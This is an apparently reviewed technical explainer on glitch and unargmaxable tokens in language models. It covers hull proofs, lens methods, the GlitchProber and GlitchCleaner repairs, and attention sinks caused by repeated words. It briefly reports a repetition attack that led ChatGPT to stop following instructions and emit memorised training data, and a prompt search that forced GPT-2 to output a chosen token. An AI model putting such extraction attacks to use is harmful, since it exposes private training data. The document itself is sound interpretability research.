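Research on unargmaxable tokens began before anyone reported the SolidGoldMagikarp failure. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved that a word inside the hull can't be more probable than every word on it. They looked for the effect in two kinds of small recurrent language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with output vectors of 50, 100 or 200 numbers. They split the words into those inside the hull and those on it, took the 500 in each set that reached the highest probabilities in the training text, and averaged those maximum probabilities.

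| Model | Numbers per vector | Words classed as inside the hull | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 0.113% | 99.0% |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | 50 | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | 100 | 8.6% | 92.9% |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | 200 | 40.0% | 97.3% |

The words inside the hull did much worse, but the gap narrowed considerably in the Mixture of Softmaxes models as the vectors got longer. Vector length didn't explain the whole gap. Among words with output vectors of similar length in one model, the average maximum was 1.4% for those classed as inside and 4.1% for the others.

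Demeter and colleagues' method of classifying words was approximate. When they checked it against an exact method in ten dimensions, nearly all the words it classed as inside really were inside, but it found only 68% of the words that were inside. For the full models, they set the cut-off so that the method would class at least 1,000 words as inside. We therefore can't tell from the study how many words were truly unargmaxable.

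Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that also handles biases. For a token *t*, it looks for a final state *h* that satisfies

(*u*ᵢ − *u*ₜ) · *h* + (*b*ᵢ − *b*ₜ) < 0 for every other token *i*

Each inequality requires token *i* to score lower than *t*. Together they form a linear programme, which standard software can either solve or prove to have no solution. The test solves for the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the winning region, so it also gives a rough measure of that region's size. It limits every number in *h* to between −100 and 100.

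Running this on a whole vocabulary would take too long, so Grivas and colleagues began with a faster search:

1. Set *h* to the token's own output vector.
2. If another token wins, reflect *h* across the boundary where the two tokens tie.
3. Repeat this up to 2,500 times, and run the exact test on any token that still hasn't won.

The fast search can prove that a token can win, but not that it can't. It starts with essentially the same check that the commenter later ran on GPT-2 small, and keeps searching if the token fails that check.

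| Models | Number tested | Number with unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, including GPT-2 small | 7 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 |
| Facebook translation models | 4 | 0 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 0 |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 0 |

GPT-2 small had no unargmaxable tokens. The fast search found a winning state for every token in its vocabulary, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". So the tokens that fail the self-score check can still win for some other state. This doesn't prove that the layers can produce that state, because the search's limits on *h* are looser than those of GPT-2's final normalisation.

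Another comment on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* comes closer to proving that. Its author used an automatic search to change some of the tokens in a paragraph about COVID until GPT-2 predicted a chosen token. By changing 10% of the tokens, the search fairly reliably made the model predict " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a probability above 99%. It inserted " SolidGoldMagikarp" wherever it could, and it never succeeded when the author penalised repeating the target. So in that version of GPT-2, the layers can produce a final state for which the token's output vector gives the highest logit, at least when the prompt contains many copies of the token. Tied embeddings may have helped, because each inserted copy puts the token's own output vector into the residual stream.

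In the 13 translation models, most of the unargmaxable tokens were single characters or noisy fragments. Only two were recognisable word stems. One of them, "erecti", appeared mainly when the tokeniser split misspellings and rare medical terms in an unusual way, much as " practition" does in GPT-2's vocabulary. The model with the most unargmaxable tokens, which translated Arabic into English, had 184. Across all the models, rare tokens were the most likely to be unargmaxable or hard to clear. Real models can therefore have unargmaxable tokens, and these look like glitch tokens, but the translation models had only 512 numbers per vector.

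Later work hasn't found the problem in larger language models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more models and found no unargmaxable words. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how a customer could look for such tokens in a closed model by working out from its outputs which combinations of logits it can produce. None of these tests covered GPT-J, the model in the random-direction experiment, so it could still have the problem.

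### The softmax bottleneck

In theory, we might expect unargmaxable tokens because a model has far more tokens than numbers in its final state. GPT-J calculates 50,257 logits from 4,096 numbers, so most combinations of logits are impossible. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. For example, Grivas and colleagues show that a two-dimensional model with four tokens and no biases can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

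The bottleneck rules out some rankings of the tokens, but it doesn't have to stop any token from ranking first. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two dimensions are enough for any token to come first, however large the vocabulary. For example, if the output vectors have equal length and are arranged around a circle, pointing *h* along one of them gives that token the highest logit. Whether a token is unargmaxable therefore depends on where training puts the vectors. With more dimensions, a vector is less likely to end up inside the hull by accident. Grivas and colleagues simulated 10,000 random output vectors and no longer expected any unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions.

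The region of final states where a token is the most likely next token can exist but be too small to matter. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) divides the space of final states into such regions. On a flat slice through this space in a small Qwen2 model, the state after "The quick brown fox" falls in the region for "jumps", and the state after "https://" falls in the region for "www". Under the paper's definition, a model can reach an output only if there is some room around the state, because computers round numbers. The main results concern long sequences, for which the regions shrink rapidly, but the same reasoning applies to a single token with a very thin region.

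Training may also fail to find a large enough region. Godey and Artzi trained models on an artificial language in which every text is a single token repeated. A perfect solution exists for any vocabulary size. A model with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens continued a sample correctly, but one with 32,768 often switched to other tokens, and one with 131,072 got most of its output wrong.

Godey and Artzi attribute the failures to how the error signal passes back through the unembedding during training. The signal has one number per token but must fit into the much smaller final state, and it lost 95% to 99% of its size in the existing models they measured. The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause. Each model trained on 41 million tokens, so each token occurred on average about 300 times with the largest vocabulary, compared with about 40,000 times with the smallest, which had 1,024 tokens.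 The failures could therefore come partly from having too few examples to learn good input vectors. The experiment does show that a model can fail to copy tokens even when the size of its unembedding doesn't make copying impossible.

### Writing the string with other tokens

A model can pass an exact-match test even if a token can never have the highest logit, because the model can still write the string in smaller pieces. Common pieces have had plenty of training, so their output vectors should work.

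In Rumbelow and Watkins's tests, GPT-3's davinci-instruct-beta sometimes spelled ordinary tokens correctly, with hyphens between the letters. For some glitch tokens, it spelled something else, such as "S-A-N-M-A-K-E-R-E" for " RandomRedditorWithNo" and "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" for " strutConnector". A bad output vector for " strutConnector" can't explain those letters, because the model didn't need to output that token to spell it. Either the model lost the string's identity before the unembedding, or it had never learned how the token is spelled.

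The model can write the string in pieces only if it has learned which pieces make up the token, and it is unlikely to have learned this if the token never occurred in training. A retokenised prompt avoids this problem by supplying the pieces.

An output fault should therefore matter most when the model represents the input token correctly but can't output it. The token's identity should then still be detectable in the last layers, just before the model outputs something else.

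## What do the intermediate layers show when such a token is processed?

A model's later layers respond differently to tokens it will fail to repeat than to tokens it will repeat, but the failure may start earlier. Better evidence of where it starts comes from experiments in which researchers corrected many of these failures by adjusting only the later layers, without supplying the token's identity. In those cases, the identity must still have been somewhere in the network when the later layers ran.

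### The logit lens

If *x*ₖ is the residual stream after layer *k*, the logit lens reads it as if it were the final state and gives token *i* the score

*z*ᵢ(*k*) = *u*ᵢ · norm(*x*ₖ)

where norm is the model's final normalisation and *u*ᵢ is the token's output vector. After the last layer, this is the model's real logit. At any earlier layer, it leaves out everything that the remaining layers will add. The lens can still be informative because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a word that becomes readable in one layer often stays readable afterwards.

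Early layers often hold information in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding can't. The logit lens then lists unrelated tokens even though the information is still present.

The opposite error can occur at the token's own position if the embeddings are tied. Before the first layer, the state there is mostly the token's own embedding row, and the lens compares that row with all the others, much like the self-score test on GPT-2 small. So the token may rank first before any layer has processed it.

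The lens can also miss a glitch token that the state identifies, because it scores each token with that token's own output vector. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, in which B, C and D have the output vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), and A has (0.5, 0). Suppose the state is (1, 0) whenever the prompt contains A, and equals the token's own output vector for B, C and D. When the prompt contains A, the lens gives B and C a score of 1 and A only 0.5, so it never ranks A first, even though this state occurs only for A.

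If the lens doesn't show a glitch token in any layer, the token's identity may never have arrived, or it may have arrived but not be detectable with the output vector. The model may also be about to write the string in smaller pieces, and the lens would then show the first piece.

### Tuned and Jacobian lenses

Two later versions try to correct for the way representations change between layers. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, they train a matrix *A*ₖ and an offset *b*ₖ to make the lens match the model's final prediction as closely as possible:

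*z*ᵢ(*k*) = *u*ᵢ · norm(*A*ₖ*x*ₖ + *b*ₖ)

Anthropic's 2026 Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses *J*ₖ*x*ₖ where the logit lens uses *x*ₖ. The matrix *J*ₖ estimates how small changes in the state at layer *k* affect the final state. If *J*ₖ is the identity matrix, the two lenses give the same result.

Neither version solves the problem with glitch tokens, since both still use *u*ᵢ. The tuned lens may even make it worse, because it is trained to predict the model's output. When the model fails to copy a token, the tuned lens should tend to show the wrong answer earlier, rather than the token the model should have repeated.

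An amateur replication compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, using 60 prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would eventually predict. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. The token's median rank was between 1 and 43 with the logit lens, but in the thousands in the early layers with the J-lens. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at only one of 23 layers, by one place in the ranking.

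This is weak evidence against the J-lens in general. The replication fitted the matrices on 30 text sequences and later on 150, while the original work used about 1,000. Excluding more of each sequence's opening positions from the fit improved the average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, so the settings matter a lot. GPT-2 is also an unusually easy case for the plain logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues found to work reasonably well on it.

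In the replication, the author found a correlation of 0.656 between the fixed bonus or penalty that GPT-2 gives each token and the log of the token's frequency. Without this bonus or penalty, the right token's median rank in the logit lens before the first layer worsened from 43 to 910. Part of the lens's apparent success therefore came from favouring common tokens in every prompt. This matters more for glitch tokens, because a rare token starts with a penalty at every layer, whatever the state contains. A fair test would compare the token's rank in a repetition prompt with its rank in prompts that don't mention it.

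### One ordinary token and one glitch token in Llama 2

Li and colleagues, who built the cluster-based search tool, recorded the ten highest-ranked tokens after every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and drew a heatmap of their probabilities. For the ordinary token "Rec", the probabilities of "Rec" and related tokens rose suddenly at layer 20. The heatmap for a glitch token had no such rise.

The timing for "Rec" fits other evidence that ordinary words become readable late in the model. But the comparison uses only one ordinary token and one glitch token, so we can't tell how often an ordinary token lacks the jump or a glitch token has it.

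All three possible faults would produce the same blank heatmap. A poor input vector might give the later layers nothing to retrieve, attention might fail to retrieve a good input vector, or the state might contain the token's identity while the token's output vector keeps it out of the top ten. In a vocabulary of 32,000, a token could rise from 30,000th place to 50th without appearing in the heatmap.

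### Comparing thousands of tokens

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared much larger groups of tokens. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425, or about 20%. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B, so most of these failures are probably much milder than " SolidGoldMagikarp".

The count also depends on the prompt. *GlitchCleaner* lists 4,743 failures for the same model, which is 1,682 fewer. Its prompt ended with the beginning of an answer, which made the model more likely to complete the task. It also excluded 229 special, undecodable or unreachable tokens, but those exclusions can explain at most 229 of the 1,682.

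Zhang and colleagues then took an equal number of tokens that the model had repeated. For both groups, they recorded the attention weights and two sets of values inside each MLP during the first forward pass, before the model had written any of its answer. Llama's MLPs have one more matrix than the simple kind. For an input *x*, they calculate

output = (σ(*xW*₁) ⊙ *xW*₂) *W*₃

where σ is a non-linear function and ⊙ again means multiplying number by number. The first factor, called the gate, controls how much of the second, called the data, passes through.

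The attention weights of normal tokens mostly lay in a low range, while those of glitch tokens were distributed more irregularly. When Zhang and colleagues projected the MLP values onto two dimensions, the normal tokens formed a fairly dense cluster and the glitch tokens were scattered. Results were similar for Qwen 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. In the Qwen example, attention weights were mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

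A very high attention weight could come from a head that is reading information from the glitch token, or from one that has found nothing to copy and attends to an attention sink instead. The attention distributions alone don't show which happened.

To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one group would have to move to match the other group. For two groups of *n* single numbers, the simplest version sorts each group from smallest to largest and averages the gaps:

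*W* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ|

In Llama 2, the distances for both attention and MLP values were largest in layers 19 to 31. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a glitch token has little effect in the early layers, but that the effect grows through the later layers until the output is wrong.

### Do errors really grow with depth?

The distances don't establish this. Zhang and colleagues sorted the tokens by whether the model had repeated them, so the groups' answers differ by design. A given final state always produces the same next-token probabilities, so if the model copies one token but replaces another, the two runs must have different states by the time it chooses the differing word. A fault in the input vector, layer 5 or layer 25 could therefore make the late layers of the failed group look unusual.

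The recording stopped before the answer began. Chat models often start with a phrase such as "Of course" whether or not they go on to copy the token correctly, so the first predicted word may be the same in both groups. But the rest of the answer depends on the vectors that the first pass computes at the prompt's positions, so a later failure can already be visible in those vectors.

The size of the activations could also affect the result. If every value in a layer is four times as large as in an earlier layer, the Wasserstein distance is also four times as large, even though the groups overlap just as much. Zhang and colleagues describe no correction for this. Dividing each distance by the spread of the normal tokens' values in the same layer would have helped.

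This objection applies mainly to the MLP values. Attention weights always lie between 0 and 1, so they can't keep growing with depth. The timing of retrieval more likely explains the difference in attention. Zhang and colleagues define the attention pattern by the weights at the end of the sequence, and in the study of copied names in Qwen3-8B-Base, that position mostly read the name in the second half of the layers. Before then, its attention to glitch tokens and other tokens would probably differ little. A difference that first appears around layer 19 may therefore mark the point where the model begins to retrieve the token, rather than the growth of a small earlier error.

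The failed and repeated tokens may also be different kinds of strings. Llama 2's failures include many symbols and word fragments, while a random sample of successes probably contains more ordinary English. The layers might process a fragment of a foreign word differently from "house" even if the model could repeat both. A better comparison would match the tokens by script, length and type.

In an untied model, the layers never use the output vectors, so a token whose only fault was its output vector could pass through every layer normally. Since the prompts contain the same instruction and pass through the same weights, any difference between two runs must start with the token's input vector or with a change in how the tokeniser splits the text around it. The measured differences therefore make it less likely that most of the failures come from bad output vectors alone. They don't show that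 either token's input vector is faulty, because any two tokens have different input vectors.

To show that errors grow, researchers would have to follow the same token through the model and change its early state, for example with activation patching, to see whether the later layers recover.

### How well do the activations predict failure?

Zhang and colleagues also used the activations to search for glitch tokens. They tested a random 10% of the vocabulary, reduced each token's activations in selected late layers to 75 numbers, and trained a classifier to separate failures from successes. They then used the classifier to label the rest of the vocabulary and checked each predicted failure with the repetition test.

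The search found 4,446 of the 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama 2, or 69.22%, and an average of 64.47% across five models. All the tokens it reported were real failures, but this was guaranteed by the final check. Without that check, the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged tokens that really fail) and recall *R* (the share of failures found), was much lower:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

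The F1 score was 0.61 for Llama 2 and 0.42 for Gemma 2B. With a recall of about 70%, an F1 of 0.61 implies that only slightly more than half of the tokens flagged in Llama 2 were real failures. That is well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the activations contain information about failure. But the two groups overlap much more than they appear to in the scatter plots, at least after the reduction to 75 numbers. Testing 70% of the vocabulary instead of 10% raised the recall only to 78.12%.

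Activations were still better for finding glitch tokens than the positions of the input vectors. In the same comparison, the cluster-based tool found 26.52% of the glitch tokens on average, although its developers had reported 63.20% in their own tests, which used different models and a wider definition of a glitch token. Yuxi Li, one of those developers, is also a joint first author of the later paper, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the lower figure.

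### Adjusting neurons in the late layers

The repair method changes the MLP values while the model runs. It first uses a sample of normal tokens to find the neurons that are usually active, with a value above 1 for more than 99% of the tokens, and those that are usually quiet, with a value of 1 or less for all of them. When the model processes a glitch token, the method adds a number β to the values of the usually active neurons and divides the values of the usually quiet ones by a number α.

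Zhang and colleagues calculated α and β from the average differences between glitch and normal tokens. As a baseline, they changed the same neurons but always used α = 4 and β = 1.5. In Llama 2, the calculated values repaired 62.58% of the failures and the fixed values 59.22%. Across five models, the averages were 50.06% and 36.79%.

The fixed values are more useful for locating the fault. They are the same for every token, so they contain no information about whether the model received "ichte" or "Mediabestanden". If the model still writes the right string after the adjustment, the information that identifies the token must already have been in the network. In Llama 2, the method acted only on layers 19 to 28, so this information was still present after the first 18 layers, either at the token's own position or further along the prompt.

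The adjustment also doesn't alter the token's output vector. A repaired token may therefore have a usable output vector, or the model may have written the string as several shorter tokens.

It is less clear what the adjustment fixed. A stronger response in the late layers could make up for a weak or unfamiliar input vector, so a successful repair in layer 20 doesn't show that the fault is in layer 20. Many of Llama 2's 6,425 failures were probably also near misses, and almost any disturbance might correct some of them. The fixed baseline doesn't test this because it used the same neurons as the full method. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would have been a better control.

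Zhang and colleagues chose layers 19 to 28 partly because changing the layers nearest the output made the repairs less effective. This fits the idea that the model needs some layers after a repair to turn the recovered information into an answer. But they report no comparison with the first 18 layers, so the result doesn't show that the second half is the best place to intervene. If errors grew with depth, an earlier repair should work at least as well.

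The selected neurons also contribute to other tasks. The adjustment lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 45.3% to 41.7%. *GlitchCleaner* reports that the adjustment lowered Yi 6B Chat's score on a set of school maths problems from 40.71 to 11.22.

The repair rate was much lower in an independent rerun. Tang and colleagues applied the method to ten other models and fixed an average of 24.63% of the glitch tokens, ranging from 12.35% in Gemma-4-E4B to 36.19% in Gemma-4-31B. The average for repetition failures alone was 22.9%, so their wider definition of a glitch token wasn't the main reason for the drop. The choice of models probably matters, and the settings might too, because the original method adapts several constants to each model. Results differed even between closely related models. Zhang and colleagues repaired 37.60% in version 0.1 of Mistral 7B Instruct,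 and Tang and colleagues repaired 20.96% in version 0.2.

The argument that information survives depends only on the successful repairs, so a lower repair rate doesn't invalidate it. But the argument then applies to fewer tokens, and perhaps only to the mildest cases.

### Training adapters to do the repair

*GlitchCleaner* (2026) replaces the hand-built adjustment with a trained one. It leaves the model's own weights alone and adds small low-rank adapters to the two matrices that produce the MLP's gate and data values. For either matrix *W*, the model then uses

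*W*′ = *W* + λ (α/*r*) *AB*

Here *A* and *B* are narrow trainable matrices. Their shared inner dimension *r* and the scaling factor α are both 4. This α is unrelated to the one in Zhang and colleagues' method. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a token from the list of known glitch tokens and 0 otherwise, so prompts without such tokens run through the original model.

In Llama 2, the adapters sit in layers 19 to 28, a range that Fan, Li and Li took from the earlier method. To choose the components, they measured Wasserstein distances in Mistral 7B and found that these grew with depth and were larger for the gate and data values than for the attention outputs. They suggest that these parts of the MLP amplify the difference between glitch and normal tokens.

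The problem of scale also applies here, because attention outputs and MLP values come from different matrices and have different typical sizes. One component could show a larger distance simply because its values are larger. The paper's ablations test adapters in other components and vary *r* and α, but they don't change the depth of the adapters, so they can't show whether the late layers are a better place for the repair than the early ones.

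The table gives each method's repair rates as its own developers reported them, in percent.

| Model | Fixed adjustment (Zhang and colleagues) | Calculated adjustment (Zhang and colleagues) | Trained adapters (*GlitchCleaner*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 59.22 | 62.58 | 88.76 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 12.92 | 37.60 | 94.80 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 34.68 | 48.11 | 88.79 |
| Gemma 2B | 35.28 | 48.77 | 69.38 |
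| Yi 6B Chat | 41.83 | 53.26 | 92.68 |

The columns use different lists of glitch tokens. *GlitchCleaner*'s comparison copies Zhang and colleagues' percentages instead of rerunning their method on its own lists, so it doesn't independently confirm the 50%.

With trained adapters, Llama 2 repeated 4,210 tokens that it had previously failed to repeat. The switch λ is the same for all of them, so the adapters can distinguish the tokens only by differences in the states they receive. This again suggests that the tokens' identity survives in some form into the second half of the model, and this evidence covers a larger share of the failures than the fixed adjustment does.

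However, the adapters were trained on the correct answers for the listed tokens, and the paper describes no test on tokens left out of training. The adapters may have learned a general way to make unfamiliar vectors usable, or memorised many of the answers. In Llama 2, they have about 1.2 million trainable parameters, or nearly 290 for each repaired token, so memorisation is conceivable. If they did memorise the answers, the states would still have to distinguish the tokens but wouldn't need to contain any information about the strings' spelling. Training on half of the glitch tokens and testing on the other half would help to separate the two explanations.

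The training and test prompts were also very similar, which may have raised the scores. *GlitchCleaner* reports a repair rate of 95.09% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.07% with the same method and model. Across their ten models, the method fixed 68.3% of the repetition failures, so the extra spelling and counting tests again explain little of the difference.

### Uncertain or confidently wrong?

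A model that has lost a token's identity might be unsure what to write, or it might confidently write something else. Entropy measures this uncertainty. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, began the model's answer for it, up to the opening quotation mark, and calculated the entropy of the next-token prediction:

*H*(*t*) = −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ

Here *t* is the token to repeat and *p*ᵥ is the probability that the model writes token *v* next. The entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token, and log 20, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms, if it divides the probability equally among 20 tokens.

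In all ten models that Wu and colleagues tested, glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens, so a typical failure seems to involve uncertainty. But the average can still include many confident mistakes, because entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely. If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others, the entropy is about 0.10 nats whether the likely token is the right one or a wrong one such as "distribute".

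High entropy doesn't locate the fault either. The model may fail to identify which token to copy, or it may identify the token but have no output vector that scores well in that state, so probability spreads over other tokens. The probability could also be divided among several ways of splitting the right string into tokens.

Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if it isn't the most probable output for any of three differently worded prompts. They compare token IDs, not whole strings, so a model that started " SolidGoldMagikarp" with " Solid" and spelled the rest correctly would still fail, even though the input vector and the layers had worked correctly. Such a copy might have very low entropy. Sorting the low-entropy failures by whether the predicted token begins the right string would separate these cases from confident mistakes.

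Wu and colleagues used entropy to find glitch tokens. Their search starts from one token, estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding space, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and moves on to the most uncertain of these. In 2,000 tests per model, it found an average of 980.1 glitch tokens, compared with 885.6 for a search based on the length of the input vectors. The difference was largest in Llama 2 7B Chat, where the entropy search found 532 and the length search found 186. Evidently, many tokens that fail in that model don't have unusually short input vectors.

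The wrong answers offer another clue. Wu and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B Chat wrote "hello world" when asked to repeat "Mediabestanden". *GlitchCleaner* gives two examples from DeepSeek-V3-0324, which returned "saysay" for "Azalera" and "abcabcabcabc" for "ennettuna". People use text like "hello world" or repeated letters when any string will do. The models evidently followed the instruction to write a string, but the particular string had little or no influence on the answer. This failure looks different from Llama 2's misspellings, such as "icheite" for "ichte". The examples are too few to show which kind of failure is more common.

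### A corrected experiment on GPT-2 small

In a student project, GPT-2 small seemed able to copy glitch tokens by simple pattern matching but not when asked in words. If so, the fault probably lies in how the model handles the instruction. In 1,000 trials with requests such as "Please repeat back the string", it repeated 34% of ordinary tokens and 16% of glitch tokens. In a second test, the prompt repeated a random sequence of tokens several times and the model had to continue it. Accuracy was just above 90% for both kinds of token, which suggested that induction heads could copy glitch tokens normally.

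The author later found that a coding mistake had made the second test use ordinary tokens in both conditions, so it had never measured the copying of anomalous tokens. After rerunning the experiments, the author reported a similar relative drop in performance and no longer saw strong reasons to believe the original claim. The correction includes no new accuracy figures for the second test.

The result for worded requests still stands, but it is hard to interpret. GPT-2 small also failed on two-thirds of the ordinary tokens, far more than when Rumbelow and Watkins put worked examples in the prompt. The student's sample prompt also has no space before "SolidGoldMagikarp". If the actual prompts omitted that space, GPT-2 would have received other tokens instead of token 43453.

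## Can copying fail when the token's own vectors are sound?

Yes, models also miscopy tokens they saw often in training. A model asked to repeat one ordinary word hundreds of times can drift into unrelated text. Models can also garble characters that the tokeniser has split across tokens, or correct a misspelling that the prompt tells them to keep. The output alone doesn't distinguish these failures from those of glitch tokens, but the two kinds should leave different traces inside the model.

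### Repeating one word too many times

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that ChatGPT could stop following instructions after repeating a single word for a long time, and then sometimes wrote out memorised training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this kind of failure to attention sinks in four open models.

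The attention sink is usually the first position in the text, whichever token is there. It absorbs the attention that heads aren't using elsewhere. Each head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so even a head with nothing to fetch has to attend to something.

In Llama 2 7B, the sink forms in three steps:

1. In the first attention layer, heads tend to give more weight to other tokens than to the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, and its vector comes out different from those of later tokens. In the first layer's MLP, a single neuron separates the two groups perfectly.
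2. In the second layer's MLP, two neurons respond to this difference and add a very large vector to the residual stream at the first position.
3. Later layers attend heavily to the position with the large vector.

Long repetition triggers the same process. After hundreds of copies of "poem", nearly every token the next "poem" can attend to is another "poem", which is almost the same as attending only to itself.

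Suppose *k* other tokens come first, followed by *n* copies of "poem". Let *v* be the vector that a first-layer head takes from each copy, *v*ⱼ the vector it takes from the other token at position *j*, and *a*ⱼ the weight it gives that token. At the last copy, the head's output is

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *v*ⱼ + (1 − Σⱼ *a*ⱼ) *v*

where both sums run over the *k* other tokens. If "poem" were the only token in the text, the output would be *v*. The difference between the two is Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (*v*ⱼ − *v*), and its length is at most

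2*rk* exp(δ) / *n*

Here *r* is the length of the longest of these vectors, and δ depends on how much the attention scores can differ. The bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The argument works for Llama because its position encoding affects only the attention weights, so every copy of "poem" supplies the same *v*.

If the head weighted 1,000 copies and 10 other tokens equally, the other tokens would get about 1% of the attention. If it gave each of them 20 times the weight of a copy, they would still get about 17%. This could be why the effect takes so many repetitions.

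Yona and colleagues prove that the convergence holds through all the layers. As the number of copies grows, the final state approaches the state the model would have if the whole text were a single "poem". In the limit, the instruction to repeat the word has no influence on what comes next.

The candidates for the neurons responsible were those that added the longest vectors at the start-of-text marker. Setting them to zero greatly reduced the length of the state at both the marker and the repeated words.

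| Model | Repetitions needed for a sink | Layer with the neurons | Neuron numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | Third | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | Second | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | Second | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | Second | 7310, 8572 |

In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't produce a sink, and the theory doesn't explain why these words differ from "the".

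### What the patch changed

The most direct evidence that sinks cause the drift comes from patching a sink neuron's value while the model runs. The patch takes the neuron's value at the second position, where there is normally no sink, and uses it at every later position, leaving the first position's sink in place. The patch doesn't change the token's input and output vectors, so if it restores the repetition, those vectors must have been good enough to copy the token.

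Yona and colleagues report that the patch works, but they support this with example outputs from Llama 1 and don't measure how often it prevents drift. They measured side effects on five standard benchmarks. The largest drop was 1.83 points, for Llama 1 on TruthfulQA, and the largest gain was 0.97 points, for Llama 2 on MMLU. They call the changes negligible, although all five of Mistral's scores fell, by 0.48 to 1.11 points.

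The mechanism may not explain every case of drift. When the researchers gave Pythia 12B the word "as" 50 times, it started to describe 3D printing. That is far fewer repetitions than any model in the table needed, and the researchers don't identify sink neurons in Pythia. A base model with no instruction to continue the repetition may also move on to other text.

In the same measurements, an under-trained token should fail on the first copy, before repetition can create a sink, and resetting the sink neuron shouldn't help. With an ordinary word, the first copies succeed, and the state vector at the repeated positions becomes unusually long as the number of copies grows. One of the prompts that Land and Bartolo used to confirm under-trained tokens repeats the token only about twenty times, so sinks probably didn't cause those failures.

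A glitch token could still become a sink for some other reason, which might help explain the high attention weights in the GlitchProber study. Measuring the length of the state at the glitch token's position would show whether a sink had formed there.

### Does the same circuit exist in other models?

The neurons differ between models, and Yona and colleagues write that the first attention layer's behaviour was unique to Llama 2. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) show in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that GPT-2 forms its attention sink differently.

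In GPT-2 small, the first layer's MLP turns the position vector added to the first token's embedding into one with huge values in three of its coordinates. Later heads add a fixed vector, the query bias *b*, to every query. If *k*ⱼ is the key at position *j*, this adds

*b* · *k*ⱼ

to that position's attention score, whichever token is doing the attending. The huge values make this term especially large for the first position, so most later heads attend to it.

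Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 passages of ordinary text, maths and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each passage gave to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the first token's embedding | 56.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7% |
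| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Skip all the MLPs | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three huge coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The sink in GPT-2 small therefore depends on the first position's vector and very little on which token is there. No single part of this circuit is essential to attention sinks in general, because other models have them without query biases, without MLPs or without position encoding.

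The convergence proof requires every copy of a repeated word to supply the same vector to the first attention layer, but GPT-2 adds a different position vector to the thousandth "poem" than to the first. Repetition therefore shouldn't make later copies look like the first token in the sequence in the same way. Neither paper tests long repetition in GPT-2, so this is a prediction.

In both GPT-2 and Llama 2, however, an early MLP adds a very large vector at the sink, and later layers attend to that position. So when testing a new model, researchers should look for hidden states with large norms and heavy attention to the sink, rather than for particular neurons.

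### Characters cut in half

Some tokens contain only part of a character. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, the Devanagari letter "ट" takes three bytes (E0 A4 9F), and so does the Chinese character "能" (E8 83 BD). A byte-level tokeniser merges common neighbouring bytes without checking where characters end, so it can create one token for E0 A4 and another for 9F E8 83 BD. It then splits "ट能" into these two tokens, with the boundary inside the first letter.

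Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, call these "incomplete tokens". They found 1,224 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 and 2,956 in Command R's vocabulary of about 255,000.

Some incomplete tokens are also under-trained. Land and Bartolo point out that the bytes F5 to FF never occur in UTF-8 text, so any tokens for them go unused. They also think merging leaves behind rare pieces of characters, just as it leaves behind " TheNitrome".

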